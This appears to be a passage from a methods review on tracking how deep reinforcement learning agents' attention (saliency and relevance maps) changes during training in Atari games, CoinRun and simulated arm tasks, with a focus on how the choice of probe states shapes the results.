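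Ball speed is easier to study because changing it doesn't alter how each individual picture looks. When the ball was faster and the paddle unchanged, the agents paid much more attention to their own paddle, eventually more than to the opponent's. A faster ball leaves less room for error, so an agent may need to know its paddle's position more precisely. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the network receives four stacked pictures and a faster ball moves further between them.

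Researchers also have to decide what counts as an object. Beylier and colleagues tested different choices on one trained agent from a simulated task in which an arm uses a gamepad to park a remote-control car. They labelled the same 100 observations at four levels of detail. The coarsest level had four objects: the simulated user, the car, the target and the controller. The next level split the user into muscles and skeleton. The third had 15 parts, including fingers, wheels and the thumbstick, and the finest treated every geometric shape in the simulation as an object.

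The way researchers draw the boundaries between objects can decide which object receives the most attention. If the car has 40% of the attention and the target 25%, dividing the car into a body (20%), wheels (15%) and an axle (5%) puts the target first, although the agent has not changed. Beylier and colleagues also caution that the map's resolution limits how finely objects can be divided.

They then corrupted the labels. With a given probability, they swapped an object's label for another, moved the object into the background, or enlarged its outline. They measured how much the profiles changed with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two profiles are identical. Missing objects changed the coarse profiles more, and swapped labels changed the finest profile more. The result for missing objects makes sense, since losing a car that receives 40% of the attention changes a profile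 far more than losing a wheel that receives 4%.

These tests cover random errors, but a systematic error could be worse because it affects every state in the same way. For example, if researchers label the whole fixed area of the Breakout wall as "bricks", the label also covers the gaps where bricks used to be, so attention to the tunnel would count as attention to bricks.

### Early tracking in Breakout and Pinball

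*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* followed DQN agents over six training runs of Breakout. At first, the network's relevance was on the ball. The paddle became prominent as the agent learned to aim, and late in training relevance moved to the corners of the wall, where the agent had learned to dig tunnels. According to Beylier and colleagues, the study also linked the timing of this strategy to network depth and replay memory size.

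The measure divides by the number of pixels, so the tunnel's growing relevance can't simply be due to its size. As with the single heatmaps, though, the increase may only reflect how many points a tunnel is worth.

In Video Pinball, the maps of extensively trained agents concentrated on a few high-scoring targets and hardly highlighted the flippers. The agents' play confirmed this, since they never used the flippers and steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty.

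Researchers can also track the total relevance on an object within a single game. The supplement to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* plots the relevance on the paddle around a moment when a Breakout agent got stuck. The total peaked about ten steps beforehand, as the agent moved right to intercept the ball, peaked again more weakly as the ball went past, and then fell to almost nothing. The agent kept choosing "right" with its paddle already at the edge of the screen, so the picture stopped changing and the agent repeated the same choice. In ordinary play, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time, which eventually frees it.

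According to the study, the network lost track of the paddle because it lacked training with the wall almost cleared. But the paddle was also half hidden at the edge, so its total relevance came from fewer pixels. The smaller visible area could explain at least part of the drop.

### Agents and human gaze

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used human gaze as the reference instead of labelled objects. They trained five PPO agents on each of six Atari games and made saliency maps by blurring patches, as Greydanus and colleagues had done. The gaze data came from eye-tracking expert players who could take their time over each frame. Agents reach different positions from experts, so the researchers trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame. Its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.562 on frames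 it had not been trained on.

The agents' maps became more similar to the predicted human gaze during training, but the resemblance remained modest. Averaged over the games, the correlation rose from 0.170 for untrained networks to 0.320 for trained ones. Maps from agents trained with different random seeds correlated at 0.924, so they resembled each other much more than they resembled the predicted gaze. Some of that agreement may come from the pictures, since blurring a bright object changes almost any network's output. Comparing the maps of untrained networks with each other would show how much of the agreement arises without training.

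Guo and colleagues used a second measure because people can keep an object in mind without looking at it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, apart from a small constant that avoids division by zero, is

KL = Σ Q log(Q / P),

where Q is the human share of attention at each pixel and P is the agent's. A pixel that people ignore has Q = 0 and adds nothing, so the agent pays no penalty for looking there. It does pay for neglecting what people look at. If people give a region half of their attention and the agent gives it 5%, spread in the same way, that region adds 0.5 × ln 10 = 1.15.

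The agents' maps became more similar to human gaze as the game score rose. Over ten checkpoints, the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.813 for the first measure and 0.790 for the second. As a control, the researchers compared the agents' maps with a map of movement in the picture. The table gives the correlation between the score and each kind of similarity, using the first measure.

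| Game | Similarity to human gaze | Similarity to movement |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| Freeway | 0.878 | 0.765 |
| Frostbite | 0.791 | −0.087 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.910 | 0.819 |
| Seaquest | 0.824 | −0.116 |

In Frostbite and Seaquest, the agents' scores clearly follow the similarity of their attention to human gaze more closely than its similarity to plain movement. In Breakout, similarity to movement follows the score almost as well, so the agents may simply have learned to respond to moving things. Guo and colleagues call the correlations significant in every game, but their per-game results for the KL measure include p = 0.054 for Breakout and p = 0.056 for Frostbite, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

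They also varied the discount factor for future rewards. At 0.9, a reward 22 decisions away counts for about a tenth of an immediate one, and at 0.9999 it counts almost fully. Breakout agents trained at 0.9 attended mainly to the ball. Those trained at 0.9999 attended to the number of lives left, which matters only much later, and those at the usual 0.99 attended to both. In Seaquest, agents trained at 0.9 responded to an approaching enemy, while those trained at higher values attended to the oxygen gauge. Changing a learning algorithm's settings can therefore affect an agent's attention as much as one would expect from changing the algorithm itself. The agents trained at 0.9 scored 15% more than those trained at 0.99 in Seaquest and 18% more in Ms. Pac-Man.

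Guo and colleagues also hoped that gaze could explain failures. They collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which their agents never scored, the maps were less human-like in these frames than usual, which the researchers interpreted as a failure to notice the right objects. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like, which they interpreted as noticing the danger but responding badly. Another possible explanation for those two games is that an enemy is close to the player just before a death, so attention to either one covers the same part of the screen. The similarity would then rise even if the agent perceived the situation no better.

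### Curious agents at five checkpoints

Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked how curiosity affects attention. Curious agents receive an extra reward for encountering things they can't yet predict. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) rewards errors in predicting the features of the next state. Random network distillation (RND) rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, which tend to be large for unfamiliar pictures. Pandev compared DQN, PPO, ICM, RND and a version of RND with a transformer (a network built from attention layers). Each agent trained for a million steps on ten levels of the platform game CoinRun, and Pandev made Grad-CAM and LRP maps at the start and after 100,000, 500,000, 800,000 and 995,000 steps.

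The ICM agent's maps gradually settled on platform edges and collectible items, while the DQN agent's maps stayed diffuse. Since the DQN agent's rewards also stayed low, its diffuse maps may only reflect that it had not yet learned the game. Comparing the agents at equal scores would better show how curiosity affects attention.

The descriptions and figures are also hard to reconcile. Pandev describes DQN's attention as narrow in one place and broad in another. The reported Grad-CAM coverage is lowest for DQN, at 28.1%, and highest for ICM, at 37.6%, although ICM is supposed to have the more precise focus. Pandev also proposes an "attention change rate" and concludes that agents learning from recent play change their attention faster, but gives no values for it. The study covers one game and shows little sign of repeated runs, so it is best taken as a set of examples.

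### Four algorithms in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, with ten agents for each of the four algorithms in each of four Atari games. They measured almost all their profiles on one fixed set of states per game.

In Breakout, attention to the bricks and the score display fell quickly under all four algorithms, and attention to the ball and the paddle rose, before the score had noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN agents later shifted their attention back to the bricks, ending with about 60% of it there, while A2C and PPO agents kept about 20% of theirs on the bricks. DQN's shift came early and coincided with a plateau in its score.

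The QR-DQN result is more informative than the DQN result. The DQN agents scored low, so they may not have learned the game properly, but the QR-DQN agents matched the scores of the A2C and PPO agents and still had three times as much attention on the bricks.

Some of this gap may come from how the profiles are computed. A value estimate in Breakout should depend on which bricks remain, because they determine how many points are left to win, whereas the choice between left and right depends mostly on the ball. The profiles of DQN and QR-DQN are computed from value estimates, so they would show more attention to bricks even if all four algorithms moved the paddle for the same reasons. This can't explain the whole gap, because recolouring the bricks harmed only the DQN and QR-DQN agents. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the replay buffer, since smaller buffers reduced DQN's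 attention to the bricks.

### Pong and the late arrival of the paddle

For finer control, Beylier and colleagues wrote their own Pong with three sets of rewards. The baseline version has one ball and the usual points. The distractor version adds a second ball that earns no points. In the dual version, the second ball passes through the opponent's paddle, and the agent also gains a point each time it returns that ball and loses one each time it misses.

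Researchers tracked ten A2C agents in each version of the game. The agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and only late in training to their own paddle. At the end of training, agents in the baseline and distractor versions attended most to the first ball, while those in the dual version attended most to the second. The distractor agents never stopped attending to the useless ball, and in a separate test they still moved to hit it.

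The opponent's place in this sequence is interesting because the program always puts the opponent's paddle at the height of the first ball. The paddle therefore indicates the ball's height even more accurately than in Atari Pong, where the opponent lags slightly. Attending to the opponent may have been another way for the agent to locate the ball, and in the versions with two balls it could also have helped the agent identify the first one.

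One possible reason the agent attends to its own paddle last is that the paddle's position is useful only in combination with the ball's. Whether to move a low paddle up or down depends on where the ball is heading. The score display, by contrast, is large and bright, and untrained networks tend to respond to such features whether or not they are useful.

### Vision and body sense in simulated arms

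The third set of agents controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles. They received pictures and proprioception (the body's sense of its own position and movement) as a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. The "objects" in the profile were these two channels.

In the car-parking task, the agent first has to reach the joystick, and the early rewards depend on how close the hand gets. Attention to proprioception rose during this phase. Once rewards came mainly from parking the car in the marked area, attention shifted to vision. In the other task, the agent sees a colour on a display and must press the matching button. Attention to vision also grew in this task, but proprioception still received more. The buttons never moved, so an agent could learn how to reach each one without looking at it. Agents trained with moving buttons attended more to the buttons.

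Among the body signals, attention to accelerations fell and attention to velocities rose during training in both tasks, which Beylier and colleagues connect with the need to control speed. Their text gives three agents per task, but the caption to the main curves gives ten, so it isn't clear how many runs these trends represent.

The split between channels is also harder to interpret than a split between objects on a screen. A picture has thousands of pixels and proprioception has far fewer numbers, so size again complicates the comparison. The researchers used a different LRP rule here, with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives some inputs negative relevance. If one half of a button gets a relevance of 3 and the other half gets −3, the button's total is zero, although both halves matter. Changes over time within one task are more trustworthy than the claim that an agent uses one channel more than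 the other.

### Testing whether groups of profiles differ

To test whether agents trained with the same algorithm have similar profiles, Beylier and colleagues used ANOSIM (analysis of similarities). It starts with the distance between every pair of profiles and ranks the distances from smallest to largest. The statistic is

R = (mean rank between groups − mean rank within groups) / (M / 2),

where M is the number of pairs. R is 1 when every pair from the same group is closer than every pair from different groups, and about 0 when the groups make no difference.

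Suppose, for example, that two A2C agents give the bricks 20% and 25% of their attention and two DQN agents give them 55% and 62%. The distances within the groups are 5 and 7 points, with ranks 1 and 2. The four distances between the groups are 30, 35, 37 and 42 points, with ranks 3 to 6. The mean rank is 1.5 within groups and 4.5 between them. With six pairs in total, R = (4.5 − 1.5)/(6/2) = 1.

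The 40 agents form 780 pairs, 180 of them between agents trained with the same algorithm. R was 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pac-Man. It was 0.97 for 100 custom Pong agents, half trained on the distractor version and half on the dual version. These values are very high, so an agent's profile nearly always identifies its group.

The p-value comes from shuffling. The program assigns the group labels to the agents at random, recalculates R, and repeats this 99 times. It then computes

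p = (number of shuffles with R at least as high as the real one + 1) / (99 + 1).

The added 1 counts the real labelling, which is one of the possible arrangements. Even if no shuffle matches the real result, p is 1/100. The reported p = 0.01 is therefore the lowest value this test can give, and the "p < 0.01" in some of the figure captions is impossible with 99 shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the same data could have given 0.001. The identical p-values in all four games don't show whether the effect is stronger in one than in another, so R is the number to compare.

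R uses only ranks, so it would still reach 1 for groups that differ by a single percentage point if the agents within each group were nearly identical. It also doesn't show which object differs or why. Beylier and colleagues count an algorithm's settings as part of the algorithm. Their PPO agents had a discount factor of 0.98 and the others 0.99, which, given the results of Guo and colleagues, could account for some of the difference between PPO and A2C. The discount factor can't explain the gap in attention to the bricks, because A2C has the same one as DQN and QR-DQN.

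### When attention and score rise together

The late rise in attention to the agent's paddle coincided with an improvement in score. Attending to the paddle may have improved the agents' play, but the reverse is also possible. Once an agent starts returning balls, its paddle's position affects the reward, and training then strengthens the network's response to it. The same updates could also have improved several abilities at once, with attention to the paddle only one visible sign of them.

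A high correlation over training doesn't establish a close link between how human-like an agent's maps are and how well it scores, because almost anything that grows steadily during training will correlate with the score. Montezuma's Revenge is a counterexample to such a link. The agents' maps became more like human gaze during training, and the enemy at the bottom of the screen became prominent, but the score stayed at zero.

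The timing is also too imprecise to show whether attention to the paddle or improvement in play came first. Beylier and colleagues (2024) marked the periods of rapid improvement by hand. The score in Pong also lags behind skill, since an agent that returns a few more balls per game may still lose every point, so attention could seem to come before an improvement that had already begun. Averaging over ten agents that improve at different times makes the order even harder to see. Aligning each agent's curves at the start of its own improvement, using a rule fixed in advance, would better test whether attention to the paddle regularly comes first.

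Within a training run, attention to the paddle rose as the agents improved. But the agents facing a faster ball attended most to their paddle and took longer to learn, about 4 million steps instead of 3 million. If attention to the paddle made agents improve, one might have expected these agents to learn faster, although their game was also harder.

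## Choosing the states on which attention is measured

Each point on an attention trajectory is an average over a probe dataset. If researchers collect a separate dataset from each checkpoint's own games, the trajectory reflects changes in both the network and the images it receives.

### Splitting the change into parts

Let a(θ, s) be the share of attention that a network with weights θ gives to the ball in state s. Here θ stands for all the numbers the network learns, not for attention weights. If d(s) is the share of state s in the probe dataset, the measured attention is

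M(θ, d) = Σₛ d(s) · a(θ, s).

Suppose training changes the network from θ₁ to θ₂ and the agent's state distribution from d₁ to d₂. The change in M is then the sum of three parts:

- The weight effect, M(θ₂, d₁) − M(θ₁, d₁), is the change on the early states.
- The state effect, M(θ₁, d₂) − M(θ₁, d₁), is the change the early network would show on the late states.
- The interaction is the remainder, Σₛ [d₂(s) − d₁(s)] · [a(θ₂, s) − a(θ₁, s)]. It is positive when attention rises most in the states that become more common.

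The following invented measurements of attention to the ball show how this works.

| | Early states | Late states |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Late network | 0.35 | 0.55 |

In the agent's own games, attention rises by 0.35, from 0.20 to 0.55. The weight effect accounts for 0.15 of this rise (0.35 − 0.20) and the state effect for 0.10 (0.30 − 0.20), which leaves an interaction of 0.10.

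Two kinds of state are enough to produce these numbers. Suppose that 75% of the early agent's states are openings, before either side has returned the ball, and 25% are rallies. For the late agent, the proportions are reversed. The early network's attention to the ball is 0.15 in openings and 0.35 in rallies, and the late network's is 0.25 and 0.65. Training therefore raised attention to the ball by 0.10 in openings and 0.30 in rallies. These gains average 0.15 over the early agent's states and 0.25 over the late agent's.

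A fixed probe dataset of early states would therefore show a rise of 0.15, a fixed dataset of late states would show 0.25, and generated probe datasets would show 0.35. All three figures are correct, but the network's weights account for 43% of the total change when measured on early states and 71% when measured on late ones. Dividing the interaction equally between the weights and the states attributes 0.20 of the rise to the weights and 0.15 to the states. These are the Shapley values of the two changes, because each is an average over the two orders in which the changes could happen.

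The state effect can also hide the direction of the weight effect. If the late network's attention to the ball were 0.12 in openings and 0.32 in rallies, it would have fallen by 0.03 in both. The average over the agent's own games would still rise from 0.20 to 0.27, because rallies became more common. Pooling drives with different levels of risk can mislead in the same way.

### What each kind of probe dataset can answer

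| Probe dataset | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | How does the response to these states change? | The agent may never meet these states |
| Generated | What does the agent rely on in its current games? | Changes in the network and in the states are mixed |
| Fixed starting scenarios, then the agent's own play | How does the agent handle the same initial situations? | States diverge once agents act differently |

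A fixed probe dataset suits questions about the network, and it works even when the agent cannot play yet. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* notes that explanation methods can track an agent's development before it can interact successfully with the game. Greydanus and colleagues did this by showing partly trained agents frames from expert play.

A probe dataset generated by the agent's own play is better for describing what the agent relies on in practice. If a Pong agent no longer gets into openings, its attention in openings has little influence on its results. But weak agents can collect poor data. In *Hard Attention Control By Mutual Information Maximization* (2021), a random policy died so quickly in one test environment that its episodes were too short to learn from.

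Starting agents from the same scenarios is a compromise, because the states they encounter match at first but can then diverge. Benabdelouahad and colleagues started their driving agents from the same recorded traffic and let each drive for up to 80 decisions. Suppose two agents choose from a short list of actions and agree on 95% of decisions. The chance that they have made identical choices throughout is about 49% after 14 decisions and less than 2% after 80. Small differences in driving may have little effect, so the states could stay similar for longer. Plotting the gap in attention against the time since the start would show whether it grows as the states diverge.

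Attention in agents with memory has to be measured on whole sequences, because these agents' response to a frame depends on earlier frames. Researchers can replay one recorded episode to every checkpoint. *Hard Attention Control By Mutual Information Maximization* shows the same test episode at several stages of a system's training. The system sees only 6.25% of the picture at a time, through a movable window. It first learned about large stationary objects such as walls. After around 10,000 training iterations, the window followed the player's position. By iteration 19,000, the system could keep track of that position from the starting point and the actions taken, so the window could move elsewhere.

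The game states were identical at each stage, so the window's new path must have come from what the system had learned. The system's input still changed, because what it saw depended on where it had moved the window.

### The same network on different states

Guo and colleagues provide evidence of how much the choice of states alone can matter. For each game, they randomly sampled 100 frames from one playthrough by a trained PPO agent and used them as the standard probe dataset for every checkpoint, discount factor and algorithm. For five games, they also mapped the trained agents' attention on 100 frames per game from late stages that human experts had reached but the agents had not.

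On the unfamiliar frames, the maps were significantly less similar to predicted human gaze in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, but more similar in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. In Breakout, the correlation with gaze fell while the KL measure changed little. The agents' weights were the same on both sets of frames, so these differences come from the states.

Guo and colleagues suggest that new objects explain the drops. In one late frame from Montezuma's Revenge, the maps highlighted a familiar ladder but not an enemy that the agents had never encountered. The late stages of Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man contain more and faster objects, but no new kinds.

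The gaze predictor may also perform differently on the two sets. It learned from expert play, so it has to extrapolate on frames from an agent's games. The similarity between the agent's maps and predicted gaze could therefore differ between the sets even if the maps were equally sensible on both.

The standard set causes a further problem when researchers compare algorithms. Guo and colleagues applied the set, whose frames all came from PPO's play, to trained agents from six other algorithms, including DQN and A2C. They found an average correlation of 0.631 between the agents' game scores and the similarity of their attention to human gaze. Agents with high scores probably reach similar positions in their own games, while weak agents may never have seen them. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect how familiar the frames were to each agent.

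### What the filter removes

Even generated states are rarely a plain sample of the agent's play. Beylier and colleagues kept a stack of four frames only if it contained every labelled object, no objects overlapped, and the stack was not a duplicate. The first two conditions ensure that each object can receive attention and that each pixel belongs to at most one object.

The filter also removes some important moments. The ball and paddle in Pong may overlap when they collide, and a ghost overlaps with Ms. Pac-Man when it catches her. In Breakout, the label "bricks" covers a fixed area, so a ball travelling through a tunnel in the wall presumably overlaps with it. If so, the profiles leave out the frames in which the agent's best-known strategy succeeds.

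Suppose attention to the ball is 0.50 in states that pass the filter and 0.20 in states that fail. A checkpoint's average over all its states is then 0.44 if 80% of them pass and 0.23 if 10% pass, but its filtered profile is 0.50 in both cases. Filtering therefore hides a difference in how the agents play. It also makes generated probe datasets more similar to each other and to any fixed dataset filtered the same way.

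Some agents produce hardly any usable states. Beylier and colleagues describe a Space Invaders agent that has settled on a poor policy and never shoots, so one of the required objects is missing. If one stack in a thousand passes, an agent has to make about 50,000 decisions to supply 50 states, and those states will be atypical. Removing duplicates also distorts the sample. The Breakout agent that got stuck at the edge of the screen could spend most of a game in one position, which would enter its probe dataset only once.

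A less restrictive procedure would keep every state, average attention to each object over the states where it is visible, and report how often it is visible. An agent that never shoots would then have no figure for attention to shots, and that absence is more informative than a figure computed on frames from outside its own play. Researchers who filter states can report the share that pass at each checkpoint. A sharp change in that share would indicate a distribution shift that the filtered attention profile may not show.

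### Fifty states from A2C agents

For their main results, Beylier and colleagues built one fixed probe dataset per environment. They took three inputs from each of 10 untrained and 10 trained A2C agents, all with different random seeds, and reduced the resulting 60 inputs to 50.

The researchers give three reasons for keeping the set of states fixed. A fixed set makes profiles comparable across training, agents and algorithms, which matters particularly for the simulated arms, whose joint positions, speeds and accelerations change substantially during training. It avoids relying on agents that never produce usable frames. It also saves computation, because they do not have to collect and label new states at every checkpoint.

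There is a strong case for using the same states at every checkpoint to keep the results comparable, and doing so also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an object's share of attention varies between states with a standard deviation of 0.2. If researchers measure two checkpoints on separate sets of 50 states, the difference between the average shares has a standard error of 0.04. If they use the same 50 states for both, and the shares at the two checkpoints correlate at 0.8 across those states, the standard error falls to about 0.018, because much of the variation between states cancels out.

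The disadvantage is that anything unusual about those 50 images affects the results for every agent. The shaded bands around the published curves show how much the agents vary, but not how much the results would change with another 50 images. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that games with more states need more images, but they used 50 for every game. Repeating the analysis with several independently drawn sets would show how much the curves depend on the choice of images.

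The second reason is less persuasive. Borrowed frames do provide a number for an agent that never shoots, but that number measures its response to situations it does not get into. It may help predict what would happen if a shot did appear, but it does not show what the agent relies on when it plays.

If half the states come from trained agents and half from untrained ones, the change measured on the whole set is the average of the changes on the two halves, because M is an average. In the invented example, this is (0.15 + 0.25)/2 = 0.20, the same value we get by dividing the interaction equally. For A2C agents, the change measured on the fixed set is therefore roughly the weights' Shapley share of the change from start to finish, within the limits of the filter.

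To study the size and speed of objects, Beylier and colleagues used different states. They collected 50 observations with the untrained policy for each condition and seed. Agents with a faster ball paid more attention to their own paddle, but this was measured in positions that an untrained agent reaches, and the effect could be larger or smaller in the long rallies of trained agents. In the 2024 version of the work, they instead let an agent play ten episodes and sampled 150 frames that passed the filter. They do not specify which agent played or whether they repeated the collection at each checkpoint. Attention to the agent's own paddle emerged late in both studies, so at least that result does not depend on one set of frames.

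### Comparing fixed and generated states in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by computing Breakout trajectories for all four algorithms twice, once with the fixed set and once with states generated at the time of each analysis. The two methods produced similar overall courses and final profiles. In both, DQN and QR-DQN agents ended up relying heavily on the bricks. The results differed mainly in how much attention those agents gave to the ball and the bricks near 1 million and 4 million steps.

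This is good support for the final result. The 60% share on the bricks also appears on states from the DQN and QR-DQN agents' own games, so it is not just a response to A2C's pictures. The details of the middle of training are less certain. DQN's early return to the bricks was one of the study's main observations about timing, but the size of such a shift evidently depends on which states are used.

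The disagreement affects DQN and QR-DQN, whose states are missing from the fixed set, which fits the worry about using A2C as the only source of states. But PPO's states are missing too, and its curves agreed. DQN and QR-DQN also changed their attention the most, so a difference had more room to appear.

Breakout is also a fairly easy test. The paddle, the wall and the score stay on the screen throughout, and both kinds of dataset passed through the same filter. The simulated arms would be a harder test because, according to Beylier and colleagues, their inputs vary greatly during training. They report no comparison for the arms or for the other Atari games, and they judged the Breakout curves by eye. The similarity would be easier to assess if they had reported the average gap between the two curves alongside the gap between curves from two datasets of the same kind.

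### What a fixed set attributes to the weights

According to Beylier and colleagues, if the dataset is constant, variation in the profile can be attributed to changes in the model's weights. This is correct for the calculation, because if d stays the same in M(θ, d), only θ can change the result. A visual artefact that affects every checkpoint equally also cancels out when the checkpoints are compared.

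The attribution holds only for the states in the set, so it is weaker than it sounds. Training corrects a network's responses on the data it learns from. Those corrections can also shift attention on other states, and training does not correct that drift as long as the agent does not visit them. For example, an A2C agent late in training no longer learns from the clumsy openings of its first games. If its attention to the score display in those openings doubles, its weights have certainly changed, but its play may not have.

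The same difficulty affects comparisons between algorithms. Untrained agents all play more or less at random, so the early half of the fixed set should suit every algorithm about equally. The later half contains frames that trained A2C agents encounter. In Breakout, these agents scored about twice as much as the DQN agents, so their frames probably show nearly cleared walls more often than a DQN agent's would. On such frames, a DQN agent's profile reflects both its usual reliance on bricks and its reaction to unfamiliar brick patterns.

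Researchers can check whether the source of the probe states matters by measuring how close each state is to the measured agent's own recent play. If the attention profile is the same on the familiar and unfamiliar halves of the set, the source matters little. If the profiles differ, the familiar half is the better guide to the agent's behaviour, and the unfamiliar half may help predict how it would react to new states.

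### Reweighting old states

Importance sampling offers a way to reuse stored states and still describe the agent's current play. It gives each stored state sᵢ a weight wᵢ equal to its frequency in current play divided by its frequency in the store. The corrected average is

M̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ a(θ, sᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Suppose the store contains 80 openings and 20 rallies, while 25% of the states that the late agent from the earlier example meets are openings and 75% are rallies. Each opening then has a weight of 0.25/0.80 = 0.3125, and each rally has a weight of 0.75/0.20 = 3.75. The late network's attention to the ball is 0.25 in openings and 0.65 in rallies, so the plain average over the store is 0.33. The weighted average is 0.55, the same as the average over the agent's own play.

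The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few rallies now count for most of the result. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². Here it is about 35, so the 100 weighted states are roughly as informative as 35 fresh ones. If the store contained no rallies, weighting could not make up for their absence.

For image-based agents, nobody knows how often each state occurs. Beechey and Şimşek faced this problem when they trained FastSVERL's helper networks on an agent's stored experience. They replaced the ratio of state frequencies with a ratio of action probabilities,

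w = π(s, a) / π_old(s, a),

where a is the action the agent took in state s at the time, π_old is its policy then and π is its policy now.

This is a crude substitute because, in a large sample, the weights leave the mixture of states as it was, even if the new policy visits some states ten times as often. Suppose that in some state the old policy moved left with probability 0.8 and right with 0.2, and the new one uses 0.3 and 0.7. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for left and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for right. Their average over the old policy's choices is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1. The average is 1 in every state, provided the old policy sometimes took each action that the new one takes.

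A proper correction would multiply the ratios for all the actions that led to the state. Such products soon become extreme, as a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000.

Even so, Beechey and Şimşek found that in Mastermind-222, the small code-breaking game, the weights reduced the helper networks' error compared with unweighted use of the same stored data, though not as far as fresh play did. The benefit may come from the finite size of the samples, or from old policies that never took the action the new policy prefers. In the latter case, the weights do reduce the influence of states where the two policies disagree.

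How the weights were applied made a large difference. In a gridworld with seven states, raw weights gave worse results than no weights, while dividing the weights in each batch by their sum gave the best results obtainable from stored data. Beechey and Şimşek also tried limiting the weights to a range around 1, a common way to keep a few large values from dominating. This reduced accuracy, and narrower ranges reduced it more.

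They say the method works only if the old policies are similar to the current one and the stored states cover those that the current policy visits. Both conditions are hardest to meet right after the agent has made rapid progress, which is when an attention trajectory is most interesting. They suggest collecting some extra play near the end of training, which amounts to combining stored and generated states.

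### Keeping up with a changing agent

Beechey and Şimşek also tried updating the explanation networks alongside the agent, instead of starting again at each checkpoint. They gave the explanation networks 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates for each update of a DQN agent in Mastermind-222. With 1 or 2 updates, the error in the Shapley values for the agent's value estimates rose sharply when the agent's returns were improving fastest. With 10 or 50, the error stayed relatively low.

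The spikes suggest that a trajectory taken from such a running estimate can mislead. An explanation network that lags behind the agent will show a change in reliance later than it happened, or a temporary change that never happened. A change in attention could then seem to follow an improvement in score that it actually preceded. Pausing the agent at a checkpoint and training the explanation network until its estimates settle would avoid the lag, but not the errors from old data.

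### When training data change the network

The decomposition separates the network from the states when attention is measured, but the two are linked during training. An agent trains on the states it encounters, so a change in the distribution of those states can later change the network's weights. Beylier and colleagues tested one form of this link by varying the size of the replay buffer for DQN and QR-DQN agents in Breakout. They used buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million steps, and trained three agents for each setting.

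Larger buffers raised the share of attention on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. With small buffers, the shares were close to those of A2C and PPO agents. Beylier and colleagues' explanation is that a small buffer contains mostly recent play, which resembles the data that A2C and PPO learn from. Among DQN agents with comparable scores, those with small buffers also coped better when the bricks changed colour. Buffer size had a weaker effect on QR-DQN, so something else must contribute to its reliance on bricks.

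The researchers changed only the buffer size and kept the rest of the algorithm the same, so this is better evidence about causes than a comparison of finished algorithms. The training data changed what the network relied on. Three agents per setting is few, but a rise from 25% to 60% is large compared with the differences usually found between agents trained in the same way.

The mechanism is less certain. Beylier and colleagues suggest that a buffer amplifies rare but informative events, such as particular patterns of bricks, by letting the agent reuse them many times. But a larger buffer does not increase the number of reuses. With the settings they list for DQN, the algorithm draws 32 stored steps after every four new ones. Each step stays in a full buffer of B steps while the agent takes B more, so the algorithm draws it (B/4) × (32/B) = 8 times on average, whatever the size of B and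 whether the event is rare or common.

A larger buffer spreads the sampled states over a longer period, so they cover more stages of the game. A buffer of 100 steps holds one short stretch of play, during which the wall hardly changes, so the bricks can't explain why one stored state is worth more than another. A buffer of a million steps contains full walls, half-cleared walls and nearly empty ones, whose values differ, so a network that estimates values can estimate them better by using the bricks.

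One could test this explanation by varying the buffer's contents while keeping its size constant. If a large buffer filled only with play against nearly full walls produced low attention to bricks, variety would be the cause. If attention remained high, the age of the data or the repetition of rare events would be a more likely explanation.

A change in attention on a fixed probe dataset shows that the network has changed, but it may have changed because the agent began to encounter different states. Two algorithms can therefore have different attention profiles on the same pictures because they learned from different pictures, even if their learning rules treat the bricks in the same way.

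### Measuring every checkpoint on several sets of states

Researchers can use both fixed and generated states by saving a set of states from each of several checkpoints and measuring every checkpoint on every set. The table extends the invented example with a middle checkpoint. Half of its states are openings and half are rallies, and its network gives the ball 0.20 in openings and 0.60 in rallies.

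| | Early states | Middle states | Late states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early network | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Middle network | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Late network | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The diagonal values, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.55, are what researchers would measure if they generated a new probe dataset from each checkpoint's own play. They suggest that attention to the ball rises almost steadily. Each column tracks attention on one fixed probe dataset, and in all three columns most of the rise comes in the first half of training. From the middle checkpoint to the last, attention in the agent's own play increases by 0.15, of which 0.05 comes from the change in weights and 0.10 from the change in states, with no interaction between the two. Someone who saw only the diagonal might look for a learning process in the second half of training, although the main change in that half is that rallies became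 more common.

Averages can still hide differences within each set, so it helps to divide the states into kinds. If the kinds are not obvious, clustering can suggest them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* describes spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks LRP maps to a common size, groups similar ones and picks out clearly separated clusters for people to inspect. On a probe dataset, it might separate openings from rallies, or reveal a small group of states in which the agent relies on something unusual.

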